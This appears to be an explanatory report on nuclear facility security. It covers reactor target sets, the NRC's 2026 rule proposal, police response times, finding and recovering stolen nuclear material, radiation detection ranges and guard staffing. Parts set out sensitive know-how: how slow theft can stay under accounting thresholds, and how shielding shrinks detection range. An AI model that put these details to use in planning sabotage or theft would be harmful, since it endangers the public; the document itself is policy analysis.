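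Power reactors have several ways to cool their fuel, so saboteurs usually have to destroy more than one thing. Planners call each sufficient combination a target set. In a 2006 proposal, the NRC defined a target set as equipment or operator actions whose combined loss would probably cause significant core damage, "barring extraordinary action by plant operators". For spent fuel, the target set was draining the pool and leaving the fuel uncovered long enough to heat up.

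Imagine a reactor with two emergency pumps, either of which can keep the core cool. One runs on steam from the reactor. The other needs electricity, from either the grid or a diesel generator. The attackers can then cause a meltdown in two ways:

- destroy the steam pump and the electric pump
- destroy the steam pump, the grid connection and the diesel generator

The attackers need to destroy every item in a combination, so guards can defeat that attack by saving any one of them. The steam pump is in both combinations, so guards who save it prevent a meltdown even if they lose everything else. If they lose it, they have to save the electric pump and one of its power supplies. Power lines run for miles outside the fence, so a cautious planner would assume the attackers have cut them. The guards would then need to hold both the electric pump and the diesel generator.

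Suppose the lines are down and the attackers have a 30 percent chance of destroying each of the other three items. If these chances are independent:

chance of core damage = 0.3 × (1 − 0.7 × 0.7) = 0.15

Protecting the steam pump well enough to cut the chance of losing it to 10 percent would reduce this to 0.05. The same improvement at the diesel generator would reduce it only to 0.11. Target sets therefore help a plant decide where to put its guards and barriers.

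But the chances are probably not independent. Attackers who have beaten the guards at one pump may be able to walk to the next. If the three items were so close together that attackers who reached one could always destroy the others, the backups would not reduce the chance of core damage from this attack, which would be 0.3.

A target set can also shrink without anyone noticing. If the steam pump is out for repair, or an employee has secretly disabled it, attackers only need to destroy the electric pump or the generator. The current rule requires plants to track changes to this equipment and account for them in the guards' plans. Guards must also make random patrols of accessible areas that contain target set equipment, and they train to spot obvious signs of tampering. Plants have to consider cyberattacks too, since a hacker might disable a pump that the guards are defending.

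### Saving the core after the pumps are gone

Even if the attackers destroy a whole target set, operators may have time to connect portable pumps and generators. US plants bought this equipment, which the industry calls FLEX, after the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan. It was meant mainly for floods and earthquakes. In the invented plant, a portable pump that could cool the core would add one more item to each target set. If operators could get it working 80 percent of the time, the chance of core damage would fall from 0.15 to 0.03.

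Operators can't connect a portable pump while attackers are shooting at them. Suppose the attackers destroy both emergency pumps 20 minutes into the attack, and the fuel would start to melt three hours after that, at 200 minutes. Operators need an hour to connect the portable pump. If guards and police drive the attackers away from the equipment at 60 minutes, the operators finish at 120 minutes, with 80 minutes to spare. If the fight lasts until 150 minutes, they finish at 210, which is 10 minutes too late.

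The attackers might also destroy the portable pump or the pipe it connects to. Under rules the NRC proposed in 2026, a plant could count a preventive operator action only if there was enough time, conditions allowed it, and the attackers could not interfere. The plant would also need dedicated equipment in place, an approved procedure and trained staff.

### How long must a plant hold out alone?

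The current rule requires at least ten armed responders inside the protected area at all times, with no other duties that might interfere with their response. A plant must have more if its protective strategy requires them.

For years the NRC interpreted the rule to mean that a plant must be able to defeat the design basis threat without help from police or soldiers, according to its *Law Enforcement Response in Power Reactor Physical Protection Programs* (2025). The rule doesn't set a number of hours after which outside help counts. Plants have to notify the police of an attack and, where practicable, keep agreements with them that include estimated response times, but under that interpretation they couldn't count on police help when showing that their defences were good enough.

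In that notice, published in January 2025, the agency proposed letting plants count police help through a "security bounding time". This time runs from the start of an attack until guards and police have stopped the attackers from interfering and operators have finished protecting the fuel. In the example above, it is 120 minutes. Each plant that used the idea would have to justify its own figure.

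NRC staff proposed the idea in 2020, and the commissioners disagreed about it. Svinicki (2020), in *Chairman Svinicki Comments on SECY-20-0070*, voted against the staff's plan. Wright (2021), in *Commissioner Wright's Comments on SECY-20-0070*, approved part of it and disapproved part. The Commission did not approve a reinterpretation until June 2024.

The agency acknowledged that it has no authority over the police and that plants can't compel them to maintain the capabilities they have promised, but it was confident that the police would honour their commitments. It seems reasonable to expect the police to be willing, but they might be busy with a flood or with a diversion that the attackers had arranged. If they were delayed by more than 80 minutes, the invented plant would lose its core.

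It would also be odd to ignore the police entirely, since any real attack on a reactor would bring a very large response. But a plant might use this help to justify having fewer guards, and the guards are the only people certain to be there in the first few minutes.

### Which guard posts could a plant remove?

Christian, Prescott and colleagues at the Department of Energy's Idaho National Laboratory looked for a way to cut guard numbers without weakening a plant's defence. Their 2021 paper, *Integration of Physical Security Simulation Software Applications in a Dynamic Risk Framework*, tests the method on a fictional plant called Lone Pine.

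In this method, analysts first simulate the existing guard force against a large set of attacks. They then change the attacks to test the plant's defence in depth, meaning its ability to cope when one layer of protection fails. Next they find the post that contributes least across all the attacks, remove it and run the simulations again. They recommend removing the post only if the overall defence performs almost as well without it. They can then look for the next post to remove.

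The choice of attacks matters a great deal here. Suppose removing a post doesn't change the guards' chance of defeating nine attack plans but lowers their chance of defeating a tenth from 95 to 65 percent. Their average chance across the ten plans falls by only three percentage points, but attackers who knew the plant would choose the tenth.

The researchers also linked their battle simulation to a model of the portable equipment. They found that the equipment could give the plant a high chance of preventing a radioactive release even after a successful attack. But how well it works depends on the attack. In the 2022 simulations by Yadav, Christian and colleagues, the equipment prevented about seven in eight meltdowns in one simulated attack and fewer than three in ten in another.

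A plant that gave up a guard post because it had portable pumps might therefore be much more vulnerable to one attack, even if it were no more vulnerable to another. The figures also depend on an invented plant and attackers, so they show how to do the analysis but can't justify removing a particular guard from a real site.

Under the NRC's rules, a plant can change its security plan without prior approval if the change doesn't make the plan less effective. A simulation that found no loss of effectiveness could therefore affect staffing. Christian and colleagues did not consider going below the minimum of ten responders.

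### The NRC's 2026 proposal

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to revise its reactor security rules to "reduce unnecessary burdens and be responsive to credible risks". The agency responded in June 2026 with the NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), which would rewrite much of 10 CFR 73.55:

| | Current rule | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| What a plant must prevent | Significant core damage and spent fuel sabotage | A radioactive release above set dose limits |
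| Minimum number of armed responders | Ten | Whatever the plant shows it needs |
| Armed help from outside | Long excluded from the required defence | May replace some guards, or all of them if the Commission approves |
| Tactical drills | Four a year | Two a year |
| Each guard's part in a full mock attack | Once a year | Once every three years |

The proposal would also remove detailed requirements for lighting and for clear ground beside the fence, which the agency considers less necessary with modern cameras and sensors. Existing plants could keep their current security programmes.

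Used fuel in dry casks would get lighter protection at some sites. If the casks stood outside an operating reactor's protected area, the owner could switch to simpler rules and would no longer have to defend the casks against the design basis threat. The NRC argues that the casks are robust and that there is no fuelled reactor to attack.

The proposal was probably not yet final in late October 2026. That month, gHale (2026), in *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd*, described a different measure as the first major change to reactor regulations completed under the president's order.

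### Industry's case

The industry's main argument is cost. Security accounts for about 7 percent of the cost of generating nuclear power, according to Christian and colleagues, and labour makes up half of that. At several plants, guards are nearly a fifth of the workforce. Plants also compete with cheap natural gas and growing amounts of wind and solar power.

These figures suggest that cutting guards would help only a little. If security labour is 3.5 percent of the cost of power, cutting that labour by a quarter would make power less than 1 percent cheaper. The NRC estimates that its whole proposal, which also changes drug testing and other matters, would save $45 million to $52 million a year. Even if all of that went to the country's 90 or so operating reactors, each would save only about half a million dollars a year.

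Flexibility is a better argument for the proposal, as it was for DOE's sites. A fixed minimum of ten guards applies equally to a plant with well-separated pumps and to one where a single explosion could destroy them all. Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, said the old rules reflected "the threats and technologies of the past" and the new ones would not compromise security. Owners also have a strong reason to prevent a meltdown whatever the rules require, because it would destroy a reactor worth billions of dollars.

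### Would a meltdown count as a success?

Edwin Lyman objects that the proposal would change what counts as sabotage. Lyman (2026) writes in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* that saboteurs could deliberately cause a meltdown as severe as the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island without breaching the new standard. That accident melted much of the core, but the public received only small doses of radiation.

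In the invented plant, guards who lost both pumps and had no other way to cool the core would have failed under the current rule. Under the proposed rule, they might still have succeeded if the containment building kept the radioactive material in, so the attackers would have had to destroy the building too.

The NRC measures releases because some new reactors don't have a conventional core. In a molten-salt reactor the fuel is already liquid, so a rule against melting it would make no sense. The agency expects existing reactors to comply by continuing to prevent core damage.

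Lyman's argument is still stronger for conventional reactors. The NRC states its expectation in its explanation of the proposal, but the new objective mentions only the dose limits. A plant that adopted the new standard could therefore argue that it needed to protect the building but not every pump. That would leave much less room for error, because saboteurs who had melted the core could then try to break open the building. The NRC could avoid this problem by keeping core damage as the standard for reactors with a conventional core.

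The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) put the objection more bluntly, describing the rule's aim as "simply to save reactor owners money".

### Fewer rules and easier tests

A rule that lets plants choose their own methods depends on good testing, because inspectors can no longer just count guards or measure the lighting. But the NRC is also reducing its role in the tests. In April 2026 the commissioners voted to stop leading mock attacks by 2028 and let the plants run them while the agency observes (Nuclear News, *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs*, 2026). The same vote approved a plan to inspect security with about half the previous resources, which the NRC described as a way to focus on the most important security issues.

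According to Lyman, the industry's lobbying group had wanted plants to run their own tests since before the attacks of September 2001. He thinks self-testing gives plants too many opportunities to make the defenders win, and he reports that 5 to 10 percent of plants still fail the NRC's tests each year. The NRC points to 25 years of experience with inspections, and a plant that has passed repeatedly may well need less supervision. But loosening the rules and the tests at the same time is hard to justify. If a plant removed too many guards, a demanding mock attack would be the best chance of finding out before a real one.

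### Could a reactor do without armed guards?

Developers of small and advanced reactors would gain the most from the proposal. A guard force that a large plant can afford could be a heavy expense for a reactor that produces a hundredth of the power. Some designs may also be harder to sabotage, because they hold less radioactive material or lose heat to their surroundings without pumps.

The NRC would judge these claims by checking whether a reactor has any "achievable target sets". A target set would be achievable only if the attackers in the design basis threat could destroy it, nobody could fix the damage in time, and the resulting release would exceed the dose limits. A reactor that had none, even if nobody acted to protect it, would be exempt from the rest of 10 CFR 73.55, including the requirement for armed responders. It would still need measures such as background checks and cybersecurity.

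No type of reactor would qualify automatically. Suppose a small reactor sits underground and can cool itself indefinitely through the surrounding soil. Destroying its pumps would not make it overheat, but its owner would still have to show that attackers couldn't block the cooling or use explosives to break open the fuel. If safety depended on an operator closing a valve, the reactor would lose the full exemption, and the owner would need a security programme that ensured the operator could close the valve during an attack.

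Some of these ideas are already in force. In March 2026 the NRC completed Part 53, a set of licensing rules for advanced reactors that includes graded security requirements (Nuclear News, *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule*). Developers who use Part 53 can choose between 10 CFR 73.55 and the newer 10 CFR 73.100, which also relies on achievable target sets. The June proposal would give other new applicants the same choice.

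A reactor that still had something to protect might rely on the police instead of its own guards. The owner would need the Commission's approval and enough barriers to delay the attackers until the police could defeat them. If the police needed 40 minutes to arrive and 20 to win, the barriers would have to hold for an hour after the alarm, unless the reactor could survive for a while without its equipment. The saboteurs in Sandia's pump example needed only about five minutes in total. Delaying attackers for an hour may be possible at a reactor under a heavy concrete lid, but it would be very difficult with ordinary doors and walls.

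The owner would also have to plan for the police being late or unavailable, and offer them periodic training and information about the site. But the police would not have to meet the training standards that apply to a plant's own guards. This is a serious weakness if the police are the only armed defenders, because they would be fighting in an unfamiliar building full of equipment they must not damage.

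A reactor that is safe from sabotage may still contain fuel worth stealing. Many advanced designs use uranium enriched to between 10 and 20 percent, which counts as Category II under the NRC's rules if there is enough of it. Even an exempt reactor with that much fresh fuel would need to detect and delay thieves so that the police could hinder them or help recover the fuel.

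## How is stolen nuclear material found and recovered?

Once stolen reactor fuel has left the site, it could be in any vehicle or building the thieves could have reached. If an employee took it quietly, nobody may know it is missing.

### Noticing the loss

Unlike an armed raid, a quiet theft may show up only in a site's accounts of its nuclear material. The Department of Energy (DOE) requires its sites to account for plutonium and enriched uranium to the gram. Under its 2026 order, each site divides its buildings into areas with defined boundaries and keeps a separate account for each area. The accounting system must help to detect falsified records as well as missing material. Sites must also consider whether a thief could swap in a substitute, such as a similar piece of ordinary metal.

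If the material is in sealed containers, staff can count them and check the seals. Powders and liquids are harder, because staff have to measure them and some of the material sticks inside pipes. Accountants compare what should be there with what staff measured:

inventory difference = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the month with 100 kg of highly enriched uranium, receives 20 kg and ships 18 kg. It should have 102 kg left, but staff measure 101.4 kg, which is 0.6 kg less. If measurement errors have a standard deviation of 0.3 kg, they alone would produce an apparent loss this large only about once in 44 months. The managers should probably investigate, although the most likely explanation may still be a bad measurement.

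A thief who steals slowly is harder to catch. Taking 0.3 kg a month causes a difference of only one standard deviation, and errors alone would make at least that much appear to be missing about one month in six. After five months the thief has 1.5 kg. If the monthly errors are independent, their combined standard deviation is 0.3 × √5 = 0.67 kg, so the total loss is 2.2 standard deviations, which is much more suspicious. A plant that checks only its monthly figures could miss a theft that would show up in the running total.

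DOE requires measurements accurate enough to detect theft, but it lets a federal official at each site approve how often staff take a physical inventory. If a site took inventory every 60 days and had no other warning, it would discover a theft an average of 30 days after it happened.

### Confirming it without losing time

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) recommends that operators confirm a suspected loss with a rapid emergency inventory, within a time limit set by the government. They should also notify the authorities and search the site, and the search may continue off-site in hot pursuit if national law allows. Governments should have their own plans for finding the material and practise them with operators. Whoever finds the material should secure it where it is before anyone moves it.

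These recommendations date from 2011. The IAEA is now updating them for the first time in more than a decade, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Strengthening IAEA Nuclear Security Guidance at a Pivotal Moment*. The recommendations are advisory, but governments have also made treaty commitments. In 2005 they agreed to amend the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material. The amendment expanded cooperation on "rapid measures to locate and recover" stolen or smuggled material, according to the Australian foreign ministry's *Developments in the IAEA's Nuclear Security Series*.

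An emergency inventory of a large plant could take days, and the police can't wait that long. US policy partly avoids this problem by treating any possible terrorist incident as a real one until the Attorney General, acting through the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), decides otherwise, according to the federal disaster agency's plan for nuclear incidents (FEMA, 2023). A false alarm could close roads unnecessarily, but that seems much less harmful than giving real thieves several hours' head start.

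### How fast the search area grows

If thieves can drive in any direction at an average speed v, then after a time t they could be anywhere in a circle with an area of

A = π × (v × t)²

At 60 km an hour, the circle grows like this:

| Time since the theft | Radius | Area to search |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 10 km | 314 km² |
| 30 minutes | 30 km | 2,827 km² |
| 1 hour | 60 km | 11,310 km² |
| 2 hours | 120 km | 45,239 km² |
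| 4 hours | 240 km | 180,956 km² |

Doubling the delay quadruples the search area. Each extra hour adds more than the last, about 34,000 km² for the second and 57,000 km² for the third.

A circle is a crude model, since thieves have to follow roads and may run into a coast or a mountain range. If a witness saw the truck turn north, the police could rule out half the area. The thieves might stop after 20 minutes and hide the material in a barn, but the police wouldn't know that and would have to keep widening the search.

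Fresh pursuit avoids the problem if it succeeds, but a chase is dangerous, and DOE's 2026 order tells sites to emphasize safety and the law. If the guards lose the truck, they can probably help the police most by giving them a good description and a direction of travel. The police can then set up roadblocks and alert border posts before the thieves reach them.

### Who leads the search in the United States?

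The FBI leads the investigation of a theft inside the United States. The Obama White House described an FBI framework for all domestic searches for nuclear and radioactive material, which brings in local police as well as federal specialists. For terrorist incidents abroad, the State Department had the lead, according to an archived description of the government's nuclear search programme. FBI staff at embassies also work with foreign police and INTERPOL to find leads on smugglers.

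In 1974 the government set up what is now the Nuclear Emergency Support Team (NEST) to give FBI agents the nuclear expertise they lack. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) runs it. Many of its members work ordinary jobs at the weapons laboratories and plants until they are called out. NNSA (2026) lists a lost or stolen US nuclear weapon among the incidents the team handles. NNSA also has smaller teams in nine regions of the country, which respond first.

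Under the U.S. Department of Energy's *Nuclear Emergency Support Team Capabilities* (2026), the team's director can depart from the department's normal rules when lives or vital national interests require an immediate decision. The director then has 24 hours to document what happened. If the team doesn't have enough people, it puts readiness for domestic missions ahead of helping other countries.

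### Why a detector has to be close

Nuclear material emits gamma rays, which resemble X-rays but usually have more energy, and sometimes neutrons. Both spread out in all directions, so a detector twice as far away catches a quarter as many. A source that produces 1,000 counts a second at 1 metre would produce 10 at 10 metres and 0.1 at 100 metres, and absorption by the air reduces the counts further.

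The detector also counts natural radiation from the ground and the sky. Suppose this background averages 100 counts a second. It varies randomly, with a standard deviation of √100 = 10 counts. An alarm set at three standard deviations would go off by chance about five times an hour, which would be hopeless for a team with dozens of detectors, so the searchers might choose five. They then need 50 extra counts in a second, and the maximum range r is given by

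1,000 ÷ r² = 50, so r = 4.5 metres

Staying longer in one place extends the detection range, but not by much. Over 100 seconds, the background averages 10,000 counts with a standard deviation of 100, and the range rises to 14 metres, about three times the range for a one-second count.

Shielding reduces the detection range further. If a metal box absorbed 99 percent of the radiation, the one-second range would fall from 4.5 metres to 45 centimetres. Duane Sewell, who helped create NEST, said in HeraldNet's *Problems hamper officials’ search for ‘dirty bombs’* that searchers need very sensitive instruments and must still get almost on top of a well-shielded device.

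On these figures, a blind search of the whole circle looks impossible. A team walking at 1.5 metres a second, with detectors that reach 4.5 metres on either side, would need about 21 hours to cover one square kilometre of open ground. A thousand teams would need about ten days to cover the area that thieves could reach in one hour, even ignoring walls and upper floors. Detectors in cars and aircraft cover ground faster but have less time to count at each place.

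Detectors are much more useful once something else has narrowed the search. NNSA's *Counterterrorism and Counterproliferation* describes mobile teams that use threat intelligence as well as radiation and other signatures. A tip might reduce the search to one street. At a border post, the police can send every vehicle past a detector, so they don't have to carry one to every possible hiding place.

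### Why uranium is harder to find than plutonium or caesium

The longer a radioactive material's half-life, the fewer of its atoms decay each second. Caesium-137, which hospitals and industry use, has a half-life of 30 years. Uranium-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years, so a gram of caesium-137 undergoes roughly 40 million times as many decays each second as a gram of uranium-235.

The gamma rays from uranium-235 are also weaker, and shielding stops them more easily than caesium's. A lump of uranium metal absorbs most of the gamma rays produced inside it, so a bigger lump is not much easier to detect.

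Plutonium also emits neutrons, which can pass through materials that stop gamma rays. From standard emission rates, 2 kg of weapons-grade plutonium emits about 100,000 neutrons a second. A sphere with a radius of 10 metres has a surface of 1,257 square metres, so a one-square-metre panel at that distance would receive about

100,000 ÷ 1,257 = 80 neutrons a second

The natural background at sea level is roughly 100 neutrons a second over the same area. A detector that registered only one neutron in ten would still detect the difference within about ten seconds. The Category I amount of highly enriched uranium, 5 kg, emits fewer than ten neutrons a second. The panel would receive less than one every two minutes, too few to distinguish from the background.

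So the material that is hardest to detect from a distance can also be used in a nuclear bomb. Sewell was talking about dirty bombs, which use ordinary explosives to spread radioactive material and would probably contain something much easier to detect than uranium.

### Seizing the material and tracing its source

When searchers find the material, they have to protect it again where they found it, which might be a private garage. Under the 2026 order on NEST, the senior DOE or NNSA official with custody can declare a National Security Area on land the federal government doesn't own. Inside it, the team can set up temporary versions of the protected areas and material access areas that DOE uses at its own sites. The couriers who normally move nuclear weapons and material can then take the recovered material away, and NNSA's weapons programme must be ready to accept it.

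Analysts try to work out where the material came from. The proportions of different isotopes depend on how a plant enriched the uranium or how long a reactor ran. Impurities may point to a particular process. Decay products build up after purification, so their amount can show roughly when the material was purified. Analysts then compare the results with records and samples from known plants, if the countries that own those plants will share them.

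This can identify the plant that produced the material but not who stole it, and the theft may have happened somewhere else years later. But the owner can use the result to decide which accounts to recheck. Matching two seizures to the same source also suggests that there may be more material to find.

Without accurate records of how much material is missing, nobody can tell whether all of it has been recovered. If an inventory shows that 2.1 kg is missing and the police recover 1.6 kg, they know to keep looking for the other half kilogram.

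### How often is stolen material recovered?

The IAEA keeps a database of incidents in which nuclear or other radioactive material was outside official control. Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026) reports 4,626 incidents from 1993 through 2025. The IAEA considers 359 of them likely to involve trafficking or malicious use and 3,147 unlikely to, and it can't tell for the other 1,120. About 14 percent of all the incidents involved nuclear material such as uranium or plutonium.

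The database includes 730 thefts and attempted thefts. Almost 55 percent took place during authorized transport, according to Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026). Figures reported by Nuclear Engineering International suggest that there were about 400 transport thefts and that the material is still missing in more than 59 percent of them, or roughly 240 cases.

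That recovery rate is poor, given that owners should quickly notice when a truck doesn't arrive. But most stolen items are industrial or medical sources, and some thieves may have wanted only the scrap metal. The IAEA (2019) reported a high recovery rate for the three most dangerous of its five classes of radioactive source, which it attributed to a concerted effort by the authorities. It had no report of a recovery for most incidents involving the two least dangerous classes, though some owners may have found these sources and not told anyone.

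The recovery rate for stolen industrial gauges is therefore weak evidence about the chance of recovering a stolen canister of plutonium, because the FBI and probably every police force nearby would search for the canister. Such a theft would also be much rarer. From 1993 through 2018, the IAEA's trafficking group included 12 incidents with highly enriched uranium and two with plutonium, not counting neutron sources and smoke detectors. Most involved only grams, and the last seizure of kilograms was in 1994.

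### Three seizures of bomb-usable uranium

In 1992 a chemical engineer at Luch, a research institute near Moscow, stole 1.5 kg of highly enriched uranium in small amounts over about five months. According to Atomic Archive's *Information on Nuclear Smuggling Incidents*, police arrested the engineer on suspicion of stealing equipment and then found the uranium. The engineer had no buyer but was trying to find out whether there was a market. The court sentenced the engineer to three years' probation.

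The engineer later said the amounts were small enough to pass as normal processing losses. A thief at the invented plant could exploit the same weakness to take 1.5 kg without making any single month look very unusual. The institute evidently did not detect the loss from its accounts in time, and the police found the uranium by luck.

In December 1994, Czech police followed a tip to a car in Prague and found about 2.7 kg of highly enriched uranium. Analysts found that it closely matched smaller samples that police had seized in Germany and the Czech Republic, so the uranium probably all came from the same place. Nobody there had publicly reported a loss.

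In the third seizure, in June 2003, Georgian border guards caught a man carrying about 170 grams of highly enriched uranium near the border with Armenia, reportedly with the help of radiation detectors. Again, no owner had publicly reported the uranium missing. IAEA's *Nuclear Trafficking Latest Statistics Released*, which covers reports through 2004, mentions no other incident with highly enriched uranium or plutonium since 2003. The case shows that detectors can find even uranium when a smuggler has to pass close to them.

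None of the three amounts reached the 5 kg threshold for Category I. But if thieves can take 1.5 kg without the owner noticing, they might be able to do it again or combine the material with some from another site.

### What about the thefts that nobody found?

Seizures give only a minimum for the number of thefts. If police caught half of the traffickers with highly enriched uranium or plutonium, they would have missed 14 cases in addition to the 14 the IAEA has recorded. If they caught one in ten, they would have missed 126. The IAEA's database can't show which figure is closer, especially as governments report to it voluntarily. In 2025 only 34 of its 145 participating countries reported any incidents.

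The traffickers in the database are also unlikely to be typical. Traffickers are easiest to catch when they have to look for a buyer, because the buyer may be an undercover police officer. A skilled thief who stole to order for a terrorist group would not have to look for one. The IAEA describes most trafficking as opportunistic and poorly planned, but that may partly be because the competent traffickers were not caught.

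Some seized uranium and plutonium may have been samples from larger stocks that were still for sale or at risk of theft, so kilograms could still be missing. But sellers have a reason to exaggerate how much they have, and some may never have had more than a few grams.

Some evidence is reassuring. No terrorist group has set off a nuclear bomb, and police have not seized kilograms of bomb-usable material for more than 30 years. Reports involving nuclear material have also declined over the long term. The IAEA links the trends in its data partly to better detection and reporting. Better detection would normally produce more reports, so the decline suggests that there may be less material in circulation.

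But the owners' failure to notice is worrying, because it means that a lack of reported losses is only weak evidence that nothing is missing. The IAEA also recorded 18 incidents involving highly enriched uranium that had no apparent connection with trafficking, more than the number that did. It has expressed concern that such uranium repeatedly turns up in scrap metal, which suggests that some owners lose track of it even when nobody steals it.

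These amounts are tiny compared with world stocks. *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026), by IPFM, an independent group of experts on bomb materials, estimates that the world had about 1,240 tonnes of unirradiated highly enriched uranium and 570 tonnes of separated plutonium at the start of 2025. If the uranium accounts were wrong by one part in ten thousand, 124 kg could be missing. Much of the uranium is in weapons, which are easy to count, so most of the uncertainty is probably in plants that handle powders and liquids.

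### How much time is left?

Plutonium can't be copied like a stolen file, so if the police recover all of it before anyone uses it, that theft can no longer lead to a bomb. The thieves also have to keep the material somewhere, and they risk getting caught each time they move it or approach a buyer.

Turning the material into a weapon also takes time. When the IAEA plans its inspections of civilian plants, it assumes that a government with everything else ready would need about 7 to 10 days to make plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal into bomb parts, and one to three weeks if it started with pure oxides. A terrorist group would probably need longer, but the police can't count on that. Thieves might need much less time if they had a finished weapon or were satisfied with a crude device.

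Given those estimates, the 30-day average delay in noticing a theft at a site with inventories every 60 days looks very dangerous. A thief could have handed over the metal, and someone could have shaped it, before anybody started searching. Exit detectors and more frequent inventories might do more for recovery than extra search teams, which can't start until somebody notices the loss.

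## How does the strategy set guard numbers, weapons and response times?

How many guards a site employs, what they carry and how close they need to be all depend on the point by which they must stop an attack. Guards who have to keep attackers out of a vault must be beside it, or very close, every hour of the year, while a search team can wait at a base hundreds of miles away until somebody reports a theft.

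### From the stopping point to the guard post

Suppose the planners at the invented site with three finish lines want guards to arrive in time even if the fence and door detectors fail. The vault alarm then has to be early enough. In the example of a 200-second response, the guards spent 80 seconds travelling. The other 120 went on checking the camera, radioing, collecting weapons and taking up positions. Subtracting those 120 seconds from the attackers' remaining time shows how far away the guards can be, if they run at 5 metres per second:

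| Attackers must not… | Time left after the vault alarm | Left for travel | Greatest distance on foot |
|---|---|---|---|
| enter the vault | 120 s | 0 s | 0 m |
| finish packing | 180 s | 60 s | 300 m |
| leave the site | 260 s | 140 s | 700 m |

Under denial of access, the guards have to be at the vault before the attack begins. Under denial of task, they can be a short run away, but they need time to win the fight as well as to arrive. If the fight takes 40 seconds, they have to be within 100 metres instead of 300. Under containment, they can be much further away, as long as each exit has a guard within 700 metres.

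Recapture has no such standard deadline, because the time available depends on what the trapped attackers could do with the material. To recover stolen material, guards need vehicles and radios more than bunkers.

### DOE's Tactical Doctrine

For ten years, the Department of Energy (DOE) had a published model for a denial force, its Tactical Doctrine (DOE, 2011). In it, DOE told sites with Category I material to place small teams on or near each target, inside rings of sensors and barriers. The guards were to start fighting as far from the target as possible and to fire more heavily as the attackers came closer.

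Barriers would steer the attackers onto open ground that guards in several hardened positions could fire on at once. Each position also had to cover its neighbours, which soldiers call interlocking fire, so that guards in one bunker could still shoot attackers who got close to the next.

Under this plan, guards had to stop attacks in the open. They needed to hit people at long range, day or night, so handguns alone were not enough. DOE wanted armoured vehicles with mounted weapons, and weapons that guards could aim and fire remotely from a safer position. Sites could also use explosive projectiles against attackers who had taken cover. Each guard carried a main weapon and a second firearm, such as a handgun, for close fighting or in case the main weapon jammed.

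In 2005 GAO found armoured vehicles at every National Nuclear Security Administration weapons site with Category I material, but at only one of the five such sites in DOE's energy, science and environment branch. DOE did not require the vehicles at the time.

Under the doctrine, guards fought in teams of at least two. DOE had three grades of security police officer. Grade I officers held the fixed positions, crewed the armoured vehicles and operated the remote weapons. Grade II officers could also move against attackers pinned down by gunfire. Grade III officers formed the Special Response Team, whose main job was to retake a lost building.

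These roles affected whom a site could employ, because a guard who can no longer sprint 300 metres may still fight very well from a bunker. In a 2012 proposal to change its fitness rules, DOE said that since 1993 it had relied more on technology, vehicles and firepower, and less on officers' ability to run. It wanted to keep mature, experienced officers, partly because it had spent so much on vetting and training them.

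To prepare for recapture, the Special Response Team trained for the buildings it might have to enter. The other guards covered its approach and could join the assault. If attackers held both hostages and Category I material, regaining the material took priority.

Guards pursuing thieves had to be able to stop their vehicle and keep hold of the material until federal authorities took over.

### Planning the ground

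A companion standard, DOE's *Protection Program Defensive Planning For Fixed Facilities* (2012), gives the steps for applying the doctrine to a real site. First, a team that includes guard supervisors, engineers and analysts studies the terrain in every direction, working outward from the target to beyond the site boundary. They look for routes attackers could use unseen, and for "dead space" that the guards can't see or fire into.

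The planners then decide on the barriers before choosing the guards' positions and weapons, because a fence added after the bunkers were built might send attackers away from them. Each position covers its own sector, which overlaps the sectors on either side. The planners test the result in tabletop exercises, then in limited tests and finally in mock battles.

DOE concluded that guards already in well-designed positions could defeat the same attackers with fewer people than guards who reach partly protected positions just before the attackers do. This partly offsets the cost of denial, because a site that keeps its guards in position all day can rely on having them ready.

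Under containment, the guards are unlikely to be in position when the attack starts. They may be on patrol or checking doors, so DOE told planners to allow for the time guards would need to move into position. The site can build good positions around the target in advance, but those positions are no use if the guards reach them too late.

Planners must also hold people back for recapture. DOE warned that using the Special Response Team too early could leave too few people for a later assault, though a commander who is losing the first fight will be tempted to send the team in because it might save the building. If the thieves get away, the force has probably suffered heavy losses, so every armed guard has to be able to help with the pursuit.

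The Department of Energy (DOE) cancelled the doctrine in August 2021, according to *DOE O 473.2A, Protective Force Operations* (Hojnacke, 2021). The same order brought in a new basic training course for guards, according to *Security Policy Updates* (Hojnacke, 2023). The 2026 order replaced it and left posts, patrols and response times to each site's own analysis. DOE does not require sites to follow any technical standard under the new order, though a site can still use the doctrine to plan its defences.

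### Almost five employees for every post

A post that somebody must fill at all times needs cover for 24 × 365 = 8,760 hours a year. A full-time guard might be available for 1,800 hours after leave, sickness and training, so one post needs

8,760 ÷ 1,800 = 4.9 guards

A US power reactor must currently have ten armed responders on duty, which requires employing about 49 people. If each of them trained for another 100 hours a year, the plant would need 52.

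DOE's forces have been much larger than this. For its 2005 report, GAO interviewed 105 guards, about 10 percent of the total at five sites. The average site therefore had roughly 210 guards, enough to keep about 43 on duty at a time. DOE requested more than $300 million for security at those five sites in the 2006 financial year, although not all of it was for guards.

Two invented forces show how the strategy changes the total. Both protect a single vault in a building with four exits, and both include a six-person recapture team:

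| People on duty | Denial | Containment |
|---|---|---|
| Four hardened positions near the vault | 8 | – |
| Two armoured vehicles | 4 | – |
| Four exits | – | 8 |
| Alarm station | 2 | 2 |
| Recapture team | 6 | 6 |
| Total on duty | 20 | 16 |
| Employees needed | 98 | 78 |

Containment saves only 20 employees here. The saving would be much larger if the site relied on the police for recapture, since it would then need only 49 employees. But it would have to accept that attackers might hold the vault until a police team arrived.

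The layout of the building affects guard numbers as much as the strategy does. Each extra exit adds two people to the containment force, so a building with six exits would need as many guards for containment as for denial. Each extra vault that needs its own four positions adds eight people to the denial force, so with two vaults the site would need 28 people on duty and 137 on the payroll. This is a strong reason to put all the material in one place, as DOE has tried to do.

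The table leaves out one advantage of containment. Its guards only have to reach an exit when the alarm sounds, so they can spend the rest of the shift on patrols that the site needs anyway. A site that chooses denial needs other people or machines for this routine work, because its guards have to stay in a bunker by the vault.

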